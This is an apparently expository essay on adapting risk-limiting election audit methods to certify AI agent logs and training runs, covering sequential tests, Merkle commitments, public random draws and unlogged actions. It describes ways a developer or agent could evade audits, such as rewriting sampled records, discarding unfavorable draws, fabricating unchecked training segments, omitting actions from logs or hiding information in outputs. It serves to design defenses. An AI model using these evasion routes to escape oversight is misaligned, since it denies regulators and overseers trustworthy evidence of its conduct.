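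The auditor can't choose a bet after seeing the record it applies to. An auditor who bets the maximum and hits a violation at record 150 can't redo the sums as if the bet had been 0.5. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, tried a test that uses this kind of hindsight by comparing a tie with whichever vote share fits the sample best. The usual threshold of 1/α no longer guaranteed the risk limit, so they had to work out a new threshold numerically. An auditor of AI logs should therefore publish the betting rule before opening the first record. The rule can be a formula that adjusts the bets as results come in, as long as each bet uses only earlier records.

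### From BRAVO to ALPHA

The simplest test of this kind is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) applied it to ballots. The test divides the probability of the sample under the reported result by its probability under a tie. If Alice reportedly won 60% of the vote, each ballot for her multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, the median expected sample was 307 ballots.

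When the reported share is exactly right, no test that allows a look after every ballot has a smaller average sample than BRAVO. But reported shares are almost never exactly right. If Alice really got 54%, her score shrinks in the long run even though she still won, and the audit may well end in a full count. BRAVO also works only for polling audits and requires auditors to put each ballot back before the next draw. Because it assumes a decision after every ballot, auditors who work in large rounds draw more ballots than they need. For a first round with a 90% chance of finishing the audit, Minerva needs half as many ballots as BRAVO.

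RiLACS, the 2021 method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, works for any list of numbers with a known upper limit, and auditors can draw without replacement. Its main addition is the confidence sequence, a range for the true average that the auditor updates after every draw. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average throughout the audit, while an ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance. The auditor can therefore stop once every value in the range satisfies the claim.

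That freedom makes the bound less precise. After 601 clean records, an ordinary interval would put the violation rate below about 0.5%, while a confidence sequence built on bets of 0.5 puts it just below 1%. Waudby-Smith and colleagues reduce the loss of precision by spreading the stake over many bet sizes, with most of it on those that suit close contests. In one variant for elections with published totals, the auditor calculates the best single bet from those totals.

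Stark's ALPHA, from 2022, adjusts its bets during the audit. Before each draw, it estimates the winner's true share from the reported result and the ballots already drawn, giving the sample more weight as it grows. If a developer reports a violation rate of 0.1% but the true rate is 0.5%, such a rule could start with a bet near 0.91 and move toward 0.5 as violations turn up. In some of Stark's examples, where the reported winner was right but the reported shares were wrong, BRAVO's samples were five orders of magnitude larger than ALPHA's. The two newer methods use the same family of scores and differ mainly in how they choose the bets.

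Bayesian audits are closely related to the gambler's method. Huang and colleagues consider a prior that gives a 50% chance to an exact tie and spreads the rest over outcomes in which the reported winner won. If an auditor starts from this prior and stops when the probability of a wrong outcome falls below α/(1 + α), the audit has a risk limit of α. For a 5% limit, that probability is 4.76%, or odds of 20 to 1 that the reported winner won, which is the same threshold as the gambler's.

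### Several claims on one sample

A developer may claim both that fewer than 1% of its agents' actions broke any policy and that fewer than 0.1% exposed customer data. The auditor can score each claim separately while reading the same records, and issue one certificate once both scores have reached 20. As with a fixed sample, neither test has to be stricter than it would be for a single claim, because a false claim would still have to pass its own test.

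The scores don't have to be above 20 at the same time. Suppose the first claim's score reaches 20 at record 299, and the auditor keeps sampling for the second claim and finds a violation at record 1,500. The first claim has still passed, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that a false claim's score ever reaches 20.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with the 2019 Canadian federal election. In Waterloo, Ontario, the Liberal candidate reportedly won 31,085 of 63,708 votes. Their simulated audit uses the same ballots to compare the Liberals with each of six rivals and stops when the Liberals have beaten all six, which took roughly 160 ballots.

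The shortcut applies only when all the claims in a set must pass. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that some voting schemes use a sample to find the winner before anyone has announced a result, and that each of K statements then needs a stricter confidence level of 1 − α/K. Likewise, an auditor who plans to certify whichever of a developer's five claims pass, and wants at most a 5% chance of any false certificate, should wait for a score of 100 on each claim.

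### Sequential tests on AI systems

Two papers from 2026 apply these scores to AI. GateAudit, Panda's benchmark audit, picks a provisional winner from runs with a limited number of steps. If an agent finishes within the limit, its result is final, because a full run would give the same one. If it runs out of steps, it counts as failing for now, and a full run can only improve its result.

The auditor keeps a score for each rival and rules the rival out when its score reaches 1/α. If a rival is really better than the provisional winner, its score has at most an α chance of reaching 1/α, so the threshold doesn't have to rise with the number of rivals. Each score is the average of four bets, which risk 25%, 50%, 75% and 85% of their wealth on each draw, so a single bad result can't end the test. If the auditor can't rule out every rival, completing the missing runs gives a full count.

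Panda also tested the method on a deliberately hard case in which a single result separated the right answer from the wrong one. Across 500 simulated audits with a 5% risk limit, the four-bet version chose the wrong winner 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for a version with one fixed bet.

The guarantee covers one fixed table of results, and that table can depend on the hardware. When Panda moved the same 18 tasks from one type of Nvidia chip to another, small numerical differences changed one agent's runs on five of the tasks, and a different agent won. A developer's log is also a fixed table, so a certificate for April's actions would cover only April.

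The evidence for the stopping rule itself is weaker than the reported savings of 54% to 87% suggest. In the live tests, the audit never stopped because a score had reached its threshold. That happened only in simulations on recorded results. The live tests saved time (about 20% in the most reliable comparison) because the short runs had already settled some results.

GateAudit's random check of the skipped results guards against a different failure, in which a short run settles a result wrongly. When Panda made 2% of 1,043 skipped results wrong, the audit without any checks named the wrong winner in 31.5% of simulations. Checking 50 skipped results cut this to 8.0%, and checking 100 cut it to 5.5%. With 150 checks, the audit named no wrong winners in 200 simulations. If the check finds even one error, the audit discards every result the short runs settled and starts again without them.

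Zhou and colleagues ask whether there is any sizable group of inputs on which an AI system does badly. The auditor deliberately looks for trouble, choosing each test in light of the earlier ones, so the results can't be used to estimate an average such as the share of actions that broke a policy. They can be used to test two opposed hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** the system meets a target score on every group above a certain size.
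- **The auditor's hypothesis:** the auditor's search will find a failing group within a set budget of tests.

Each hypothesis has its own score. If the first score reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the system has a weak spot. If the second does, the auditor concludes that the system has passed this auditor's search. At most one of the hypotheses is true, so at most one score can lead to a false conclusion, and both can use the 5% threshold. A few bad results can expose a weak spot early, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than chance before the budget is used up, because the auditor might still find something.

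One experiment used GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with a simulated system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could prove it in 15 to 25 observations, but auditors who sampled evenly across subjects often passed the system. That result is formally correct, because the system did pass their search, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the system has no weak spots. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass supports that conclusion only if the auditor's search would eventually find any failing group, and only as the budget grows without limit.

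The other experiment was an audit of a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The researchers set the target at 83%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what the categories were. A random sample would have given a sound estimate of overall agreement but could easily have missed the category at 58%.

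### When nobody can read the whole log

Election audits can end quickly. Virginia's audit of a House of Delegates race in November 2025 met its 10% risk limit in the first round, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Risk-limiting Audits* page. But audits need a rule for when the first round isn't enough. Under Washington State's administrative code (*WAC 434-261-117*), an audit that has not met its limit continues until it does or until it becomes a full hand count. Officials can also switch to a full count at any time, for any reason, without raising the risk.

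Hall and colleagues call an audit risk-limiting only if it has a known minimum chance of counting every ballot when the outcome is wrong. By that standard, an audit of a log that nobody can read in full isn't risk-limiting. The log may be too long to read, or the developer may have promised its customers that outsiders won't read their messages.

An election audit will probably correct a false result and is certain to confirm a true one. If the auditor of a log sets a maximum sample size and refuses to certify when the score hasn't reached 20 by then, the audit will still probably refuse a false claim, though it can't correct it. However, it no longer guarantees that a true claim will pass.

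With bets of 0.5 and a maximum of 1,000 records, a developer whose true violation rate is 0.1% gets the certificate about 95% of the time. A developer with a rate of 0.5% gets it only about 21% of the time, even though that claim is also true. A false claim with a rate of exactly 1% passes about 1% of the time, well under the risk limit, because stopping at 1,000 records also reduces its chances of passing.

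A refusal to certify is therefore weak evidence against a developer. Hall and colleagues similarly note that in elections it is generally neither legal nor wise to change a result on statistical grounds alone, since the original result might have been right. To show that a claim is false, a regulator needs a second score, built from bets on violations at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were 1%. If the true rate were 5%, this score would reach 20 after roughly 100 records on average, given well-chosen bets. Both scores can use the 5% threshold because the claim can't be both true and false, the same reason as in Zhou and colleagues' method. The audit can then end with the claim certified, refuted or undecided.

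Even if an audit ends undecided, the auditor can report the lowest limit that the records support, because the confidence sequence covers every possible limit at once. With bets of 0.5 and four violations in 1,000 records, for example, the auditor could state that the violation rate is below about 1.2%. That may be enough for a regulator, and the developer can withdraw the stronger claim.

The developer's staff or a model could also do the full reading, labeling all 10 million records and publishing the new total. The auditor could then test those labels on a fresh sample, and outsiders would see only the sampled records. But the auditor would still have to allow for mistakes in the labels, and might need a large sample if the new total was close to the limit.

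If the auditor later gets permission to read more records, it is safest to continue from the old score. A score of 6 after 1,000 records remains 6 when sampling resumes. Starting again from 1 with a new sample would give a false claim another chance, of up to 5%, of being certified. A developer who could ask for a new audit after every refusal might need only 14 attempts to have a better than even chance of getting a false claim certified.

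## Fixing the record before the sample is drawn

Even a sound stopping rule fails if the developer can edit the log after learning which records the auditor will read. If 1% of the 10 million agent actions broke the policy, a sample of 299 records contains about three violations on average. A developer who knew the sample in advance could rewrite those few records, leave the rest of the 100,000 violations as they are, and pass every time.

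To prevent this, the developer and the auditor have to follow five steps in order:

1. The developer closes the log, so that nobody can add records to it.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the closed log (a short value that exposes any later change) and the number of records.
3. Someone generates a random number in public.
4. The auditor computes the sample from that number, using a rule published beforehand, and anyone else can repeat the calculation.
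5. The developer opens the chosen records, and the auditor checks each one against the commitment.

The table shows what goes wrong if two neighboring steps trade places.

| Wrong order | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Commitment before the log closes | The developer puts the worst actions in later records, which the commitment doesn't cover |
| Random number before the commitment | The developer works out the sample and cleans up the violations in it |
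| Sample before the random number | Whoever picks the sample can favor the developer or tip it off |
| Opening before the sample | The developer hands over 299 clean records of its own choosing |

Any other wrong order contains at least one of these four mistakes. The rule in step 4 also has to come before the random number, or someone could try several rules until one gave a clean sample.

Some election rules set dates so that the record is fixed before the sample is drawn. Under Washington's *WAC 434-261-116*, counties that audit by polling must submit their verified manifests by 5 p.m. on the sixth day after the election, and the state generates the random number on the seventh. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require counties to hash and upload their manifests and vote records even when they are only practicing.

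### How a commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, which is always 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer could therefore commit to a log by publishing the hash of the whole file, but the auditor would then need the whole file to check a single record.

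A Merkle tree, which is a hash built up in pairs, removes that problem. Suppose the log has four records, A, B, C and D. The developer computes

a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D),

ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d),

root = H(ab, cd),

and publishes the root. If the sample includes C, the developer shows the auditor C itself and the two hashes d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals the published root, C is exactly what the developer committed to in the third position. The auditor has not seen A, B or D. For a log of 10 million records, the developer has to supply 24 hashes with each opened record, or 768 bytes.

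The auditor sees the hash d and can work out D if it is easy to guess. For example, someone who knows that D is either "complied" or "broke policy" can hash both and see which one matches. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011), which uses a commitment inside a risk-limiting audit, addresses this by adding a salt, a secret random number, to each item before hashing it. It recommends salts of at least 128 bits. The risk limit depends on the commitment being binding, so that officials can't open it to a different value later. The commitment must also be hiding, so that outsiders can't learn the value early, but this protects voters' privacy and doesn't affect the risk limit.

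The developer has to fix the number and order of the records as well as their contents, since the sample is a list of positions. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype for AI logs that signs the record count and the first and last sequence numbers along with the root. The auditor should also check that each opened record carries its own position number, because otherwise a developer could fill the tree with copies of one clean record.

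*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique within a single model response. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation, then opens a few of them along a random path from the output back to the input. This takes the provider milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof, but the opened values reveal some information about the model.

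A successful opening proves that the record has not changed since the developer published the root. It doesn't prove that the record was true or that the log was complete, because a false entry written before the log closed will still open successfully, and an action that nobody logged isn't in the tree. Beshane adds that whoever holds the signing key could drop records before sealing them, or keep two versions of the history and show them to different people. The developer should therefore publish the root where customers, regulators and auditors will all see the same value.

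A commitment can also keep the reported results from influencing the people who check the sample. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information* page describes an audit in which 138 counties counted a sample of ballots by hand. Publishing the machine totals beforehand might have given the counters a "number to hit", so the state published only a hash of the totals and the manifests. Once the totals are public, anyone can hash them and confirm that they match. A developer who labels every action "complied" or "broke policy" could likewise publish only a hash of the labels, so that the people judging the sampled actions don't know how the developer labeled them.

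### A public draw that happens once

Georgia rolls dice to generate the random number it uses to select ballots for audits. On 28 May 2026, after the state's primaries, twenty participants each rolled a ten-sided die at a public event (Georgia Recorder, 2026). The twenty digits determined which ballot batches workers in all 159 counties would count. State employees rolled twenty dice again on 12 November to begin a record 20 audits (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026).

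All twenty digits need to stay unknown until the commitment is public. A developer who knew nineteen of them could narrow the sample to ten possibilities, which together contain at most 2,990 records. If 1% of the log were violations, altering about 30 records would let the developer pass whichever sample was drawn.

Benaloh and colleagues use the dice rolls as the seed for a published computer program that produces a series of numbers between 0 and 1. The auditor multiplies each number by the number of records and rounds up. In a log of 10 million records, 0.41730526 selects record 4,173,053. Anyone who watched the dice can run the same program and get the same sample.

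Benaloh and colleagues also state that the seed "should be selected only once". A log with exactly 1% violations passes a sample of 299 about 5% of the time, so a developer who could discard unfavorable draws would need about 20 tries on average to pass. The developer could discard a draw without admitting it, by saying that a die rolled off the table or a file failed to load, or by withdrawing from the audit and applying again the next week. The rules should define a valid roll in advance and treat a withdrawal after the draw as a failed audit.

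If the seed came from the commitment alone, the developer could discard unwanted samples in private before publishing anything. Changing a single salt changes the root, which changes the sample, and recomputing the root takes only about 25 hashes. A computer could make 20 tries in a fraction of a second. Part of the seed must therefore come from an outside source and become known only after the commitment is public.

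Dice are impractical if the audit has to make selections all day. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, design a network in which strangers run AI models on their own graphics cards for pay, and an auditor repeats some of the jobs. The random numbers come from a beacon, a public source that releases a new one at set times. Before a job starts, the job's signed terms name a future release. The worker returns the answer, and the receipt goes into a public log. Only after the deadline for logging does the beacon value come out, and the auditor then repeats the job if

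H(label, H(receipt), beacon value) / 2²⁵⁶ < p,

where p is the published audit rate and the label is a fixed piece of text. The left side behaves like a random number between 0 and 1, so each job has a chance p of selection. Anyone can redo the calculation for every receipt in the log, which means the operator can't quietly spare a favored worker. If a receipt is missing, the job goes to a dispute process, because otherwise workers could avoid an audit by losing the receipt.

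The sample size varies under this rule. If p is set to select 299 records from 10 million on average, the actual number would usually fall between about 265 and 335. An auditor who needs exactly 299 could instead take the records with the 299 lowest numbers.

Lin and Zhang want to make cheating unprofitable, which takes far fewer checks than certifying a low rate of cheating. In their example, a worker who handles 2,000 jobs a day gets about 0.32 checks a day, each of them a repeated job. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable because a worker who is caught loses a week's unpaid earnings. But if this worker cheated on 1% of jobs, and each check had a 90% chance of recognizing a cheat, it would take about 350 days on average to catch one. The penalty might well deter the worker, but an auditor would learn very little about the cheating rate from a month in which no cheating was caught.

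The public draw is also still a plan. Lin and Zhang describe one live network, BeeNet, as an early instance of their design, but its operator runs the audits itself.

### When to draw during a training run

A training run saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state that can take up a lot of space. Two 2026 designs divide the run into segments and have a verifier repeat a few of them, chosen at random, from the saved checkpoints. One design draws the segments during the run, and the other draws them at the end.

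*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer commit to the checkpoints at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). The random number that chooses the segments comes from something that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The trainer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest. In tests on very small models, of at most 500,000 parameters, this cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

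Each commitment comes before its own draw, but Nguyen and colleagues point out a remaining flaw. Because the total number of draws is fixed, the trainer knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run, and can make that part up. With ten draws spread over 25 epochs, the last draw would leave nearly two epochs unchecked on average. The usual detection formula for random checks holds only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment its own independent chance of selection, so that the trainer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones. The number of checks would then vary from run to run.

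They have not tested this order. In their experiments, they drew all the segments at the start of each run and did not build the ledger commitments. This made no difference to the attacks they tried, because none of those attacks reacted to the draws. How well the system would work against a trainer who watches the draws and reacts to them is still unknown.

The ledger would also help reveal repeated attempts. If 10% of a run's segments are fabricated, the run has up to a 35% chance of passing ten checks, so a trainer who kept submitting such runs might expect to pass on about the third attempt. The planned ledger keeps every submission with its verdict, so a reader could see how many failures came before the pass.

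Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, wait until training is over. The provider commits to the final model and to the full sequence of checkpoints. Then the protocol computes

seed = H("audit", root of the final model, root of the checkpoints, later public random value).

The provider can't exploit the last draw, because by then it has nothing left to fabricate. The commitment also links the segments. Each must start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, except the first, which must start from the agreed initial model, and the last must end at the delivered model. SciCheck as described lacks these links, so a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues leave checking these links to a later version.

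The provider must store every committed checkpoint until the sample is drawn. Su and colleagues reduce the storage needed by saving fewer checkpoints. For a million-step run that trains a small part of a language model, they calculate that saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from 90.60 TiB to 46.48 GiB. This divides the run into 500 segments. If the verifier reruns 25 of them, a provider who cheated in only one has a 95% chance that it won't be checked, so the protocol also requires a deposit that the provider loses if a check fails.

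An agent log is much easier to store. At 10 kilobytes per record, the 10 million actions would fill about 100 gigabytes, so an auditor could reasonably wait until the end of the month and draw the sample once.

### Logs that never stop

An agent log has no natural end, so the developer has to close it in batches. Beshane's prototype gives each batch its own signed root and includes the hash of the previous batch's statement, so nobody can later remove a day from the middle without breaking the chain. Sealing a batch of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, so sealing the month's log would take about ten seconds of computing.

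Until a batch is sealed, the developer can still change or drop records in it. If the log is sealed only at midnight, the developer has the rest of the day to delete the record of a violation that happened at nine in the morning. Sealing takes so little computation that there is little reason not to do it every hour or even every minute.

A crash can also erase records before they reach the disk. Beshane's system handled about 242 records a second when it waited for each record to be safely stored before letting the action proceed, and about 27,000 when it didn't wait. This developer's ten million actions a month average about four a second, so it could wait for each record unless its traffic came in large bursts. Each wait added about 16 milliseconds, which would hardly slow most agents.

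The auditor can draw one sample from all the month's batches or, as each batch closes, select each of its records independently with the same fixed probability. Fixing the total at 299 records and revealing the selections day by day would repeat SciCheck's flaw. If the last selection fell on the 28th, the agents could break the policy for the rest of the month without any risk of being sampled.

A sequential audit also needs records to remain available after the first draw, because the auditor may have to keep sampling. SciCheck deletes everything that the draw doesn't select, which rules out both a larger sample and a full count later. An auditor who has set a maximum of 1,000 records can partly solve this by drawing all 1,000 at once, in random order. The developer keeps those and may delete the others, and the auditor reads them in order until the stopping rule allows a certificate or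 the records run out.

Lin and Zhang handle private inputs similarly. Their public log contains hashes and accounts but no prompts. The service keeps the inputs an audit might need under restricted access, deletes them when the challenge period ends, and tells users it does this. A shorter challenge period protects privacy better but leaves less time for an audit.

### Records the developer can't produce

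Sometimes the auditor draws a committed record that the developer can't produce. If the auditor then drew a replacement, a dishonest developer could claim to have lost the records of the three or so violations in each sample and pass every time.

Election auditors have a stricter rule. Suppose the random number points to the 142nd ballot in the 89th box, but the box holds only 140. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2018) calls the missing ballot a phantom. The auditor treats it as a ballot showing whatever would hurt the reported winner most. In a polling audit, that means a vote for every loser, even if the election rules don't allow that.

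To see why this preserves the risk limit, suppose the 89th box is two ballots short because somebody put them in another box, where the manifest doesn't list them. If they were moved back, every ballot would have the correct chance of selection, and the ordinary proof would apply. Changing those two ballots to the worst possible votes can only weaken the evidence for the reported winner. So if that winner really lost, the audit is at least as likely to reach a full count as it would be with a perfect manifest.

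The auditor needs an upper limit on the total number of ballots, but doesn't have to find out how many are missing. Only the missing ballots that the sample hits count against the winner. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and there could be as many as 24,000, the auditor draws numbers up to 24,000 and treats any number above 22,371 as a phantom ballot. Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could help if there is no upper limit or only a very loose one.

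In the agent log, a record that the developer can't open counts as a violation and gets the value 0. The 5% risk limit holds even if the developer decides what to withhold after seeing the sample. Withholding a record replaces its true value with the lowest possible one, so the test martingale grows no more on that draw than it would have with the real record.

The rule penalizes an honest developer for gaps in its log. Suppose 0.1% of the actions broke the policy and the developer has lost another 0.4% of the records. The auditor has to treat the violation rate as 0.5%, and with well-chosen bets the average sample rises from about 445 records to about 1,940. If 0.9% are missing, the assumed rate reaches 1% and the developer can no longer expect a certificate, even though its claim is true.

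A developer may be legally required to create some of those gaps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have their personal data erased, and a developer may also have promised its customers quick deletion. An auditor who counts every erased record as a violation would penalize developers for obeying the law. But ignoring erased records is also risky, because customers whose agent did something harmful may be more likely to request erasure, and a dishonest developer could encourage them to.

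The developer can reduce this conflict by committing to each field of a record separately. It could then erase a customer's name and message while keeping the action, the permission the agent had and the time. It should also erase the salts for the deleted fields, so that nobody can test guesses against the hashes left in the tree. This works for a policy about deleting files, where the action may show whether the agent complied, but not for a policy about misleading customers, where the auditor would need to read the erased message.

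The developer could also narrow the claim to records that nobody asked it to erase. The auditor would then need to confirm that the erasure requests were genuine, and the certificate would no longer cover the customers who made them. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could judge each record before the developer erases it and commit to the verdict. That would keep the record in the audit, but someone outside the company would have to read the messages that customers wanted erased.

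## Records that were never written

A commitment exposes changes to the records in a log, but it can't reveal an action that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example. A firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent to outsiders in March. The agent's log contains three such emails, and all its signatures and hashes are valid. But the firm's mail gateway, a separate system that handles all outgoing email, delivered four from the agent's account. Nobody can tell from the log whether the agent sent the fourth email or a person used the same account.

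Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sent three approved emails. In the other, it also sent a fourth, unapproved email and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log can never confirm that every email was approved. But a single email from the agent is enough to refute that claim, if a complete record of approvals contains no approval for that email.

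Hash chains can't reveal records that were never written, because a line that nobody wrote leaves no gap in the chain (Theodoro, 2026, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*). Financial auditors face the same problem. The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, warns in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor might instead sample shipping documents, which can exist even if nobody recorded the sale. The auditor of an agent log similarly needs a record that the developer doesn't control.

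### How missing actions weaken a certificate

Let u be the share of all actions that are missing from the log, and let p be the highest violation rate that the logged actions could have. The auditor knows nothing about the missing actions, so has to allow for the possibility that all of them broke the policy. The logged actions then contribute at most (1 − u)p to the overall violation rate, and the missing ones contribute at most u:

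overall violation rate ≤ (1 − u)p + u.

If 5% of all actions are missing from the log (u = 5%) and at most 1% of the logged ones are violations (p = 1%), then at most 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95% of all actions are violations. For the log of 10 million actions, 5% missing means that about 526,000 more were never recorded. Checking more records can lower p but not u. Even if the auditor read all 10 million records and found no violations, the bound would still be 5%.

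To certify that fewer than 1% of all actions broke the policy, the auditor has to show that the rate among logged actions is below (1% − u)/(1 − u). The table shows how many records the auditor must sample to do this if the sample contains no violations.

| Share of actions missing | Logged violation rate must be below | Clean records needed at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.90% | 332 |
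| 0.5% | 0.50% | 595 |
| 0.9% | 0.10% | 2,968 |
| 1% or more | Not possible | No number is enough |

An action that nobody logged has no position in the log, so the auditor cannot draw it and count it as a violation, as they could with a committed record that the developer later lost. The auditor needs another way to bound the number of unlogged actions.

If that limit is itself an estimate that could be wrong, the auditor has to divide the 5% risk limit between the estimate and the sample. Giving each 2.5% raises the number of clean records needed from 595 to 733 when 0.5% of actions are missing.

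### The same problem with paper ballots

Election auditors depend on the manifest for the number of ballots in each box. Suppose one box has 49 ballots, all for Alice, and another has 51, all for Bob, so Bob won. If the manifest swaps the two counts, auditors will draw from Alice's box 51% of the time, and a larger sample will make them more confident that Alice won. Fuller and colleagues use this example to show that manifest errors about as large as the margin can void the risk limit.

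The obvious remedy is to count the paper in every box by hand, which they estimate would take nearly 14,000 hours for California's 16 million ballots. They propose combining two cheaper lists. The voting machines report an exact number of ballots for each batch, but auditors can't trust these numbers, because the audit is supposed to work even if the machines are faulty. Officials can also weigh the batches or measure the stacks. That gives them trusted figures, but only to within about 5%. The test then has two stages:

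1. Auditors compare the two lists. If any machine count is outside the range that the rough figure allows, the test fails.
2. Auditors draw batches at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen, and count the ballots in each by hand. If any machine count is off by more than a small tolerance, the test fails.

Passing the second stage is good evidence, by the detection formula, that few ballots are in badly miscounted batches. The first stage limits how wrong those batches can be. The auditors subtract the possible remaining error from the margin and reserve part of the risk limit for the chance that the test missed something.

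For California, with a margin of 3%, Fuller and colleagues calculate that auditors could count about 21,000 ballots for the manifest, or roughly 23 batches of average size. A comparison audit would then need to check 836 ballots instead of 263, but the whole job would take 32 hours, about 1/438 of the time needed with a full manifest. For polling audits, the time would fall by a factor of 27. These figures come from a model with assumed handling times, such as 35 seconds to retrieve a ballot, and no state has tested them in practice. A single miscounted batch in the sample would also make the audit inconclusive.

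The saving is only a factor of 10 for a new method called direct ballot selection. Auditors draw a paper ballot, read the identifier printed on it, and look up the machine's record with that identifier. They don't have to search a box for a particular ballot, but duplicate identifiers can hide false entries. If three ballots share an identifier, they all lead to the same machine record, and two other machine records may match no ballot. Auditors who start from the paper will never reach those two records, so a cheat could put any votes in them.

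Fuller and colleagues therefore stop the audit if any two sampled ballots have the same identifier. The sample needed for this check grows with the square root of the number of ballots, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two who share a birthday. With Georgia's 5 million ballots and a 2% margin, the check still needs about 50,000 ballots, while comparing votes needs only about 5,000.

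An auditor who looks up each email from the mail gateway in the agent's log could have the same problem, because one innocent log entry might match several real emails. Fixing it takes much less work here, since a program can search both lists for repeated identifiers.

Fuller and colleagues also show that a comparison audit needs only an upper limit on the number of ballots. An upper limit is enough for an agent log too. If the log has 10 million records and the auditor knows that no more than 10.05 million actions took place, at most 0.5% of the actions are missing from the log.

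### Counters and second logs

A trusted counter that every action must pass through numbers each one, so the last number is the total. Numbering records inside the developer's log, as Beshane's prototype does, isn't enough, because an action that never reaches the log doesn't get a number.

If a counter numbers each record, the auditor has to be able to read its last number. If the numbers survive only on the records themselves, the auditor can detect losses in the middle from gaps, but has to estimate how many records are missing from the end. Theodoro simulated this kind of counter and found that when records disappeared one by one, the 95% interval for the total contained the true value 94% of the time. That fell to 0.2% when one action in 20 bypassed the counter, and to zero when records disappeared in blocks of 12.

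An independent second log can show which actions are missing as well as how many. *Hearsay* (2026) describes one for an agent's "harness", the software that runs the model and carries out its actions. A separate process, which the harness doesn't control, records every request to the model and every reply. A program then compares this second log with the harness's own. Any entry found only in the second log was omitted from the harness's log, and any entry found only in the harness's log was invented or altered. Zhao reports a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which the second log exposed all 28 and a hash chain on the harness's log exposed none.

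If a program can match the two logs completely, the auditor knows exactly how many entries are missing from the developer's log. Otherwise, the auditor can draw the sample from the second log and treat an entry with no match as a violation, like a phantom ballot. Either way, the second log has to list each action separately. If a model's reply contains a script that deletes 500 files, a log of replies may have one entry for all 500 deletions.

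Blocking any action that hasn't been logged is safer still. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning a random subset of a model's responses to check that nobody has tampered with them. It assumes that a trusted log contains every input and output, and that no output can leave the data center unless it matches an input. The random checks need both assumptions because a response missing from the log can't be selected for a rerun.

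### Hashing traffic at the data center's boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose a second record for an entire data center. A device on every network link to the outside world computes a hash for each group of data packets. The auditor receives the hashes, and the developer stores the data. The auditor later picks hashes at random, and the developer must produce the matching data. A separate, secure facility then reruns the computations to check that they produce this data.

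The hashes come from the network traffic itself, so the auditor's list of hashes includes traffic the developer never logged and serves as a manifest of everything that crossed the boundary. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so the developer can confirm that the auditor receives only hashes, and neither side has to trust the other's processors.

The design depends on someone monitoring the building to make sure that no traffic bypasses the device, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that job to others. They note that information could also escape by radio, through power lines or as heat. They expect the largest leak through the device itself to be information hidden in the model's ordinary outputs.

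Work that stays inside the building doesn't produce a hash, so an agent that edits files on a server in the same data center could go unrecorded. The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving unnoticed, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. It also provides no information about chips in another building. A hash may cover many actions or only part of one, so the auditor would still have to work out how many actions the traffic represents.

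Storage seems affordable. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the developer would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce that cost. But the device is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say it needs testing.

### Estimating what every log missed

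When several logs exist but none is complete, and no counter covers everything, an auditor may still be able to estimate the total with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of the population.

To apply this to an agent, suppose the auditor has two records of its work. One is its telemetry, the activity reports that the software sends as it runs. The other is the end state, meaning the files, database entries and sent messages that exist when the agent finishes. The end state doesn't show actions the agent later undid or overwrote. Suppose telemetry contains 900 actions, the end state shows 600, and 540 appear in both.

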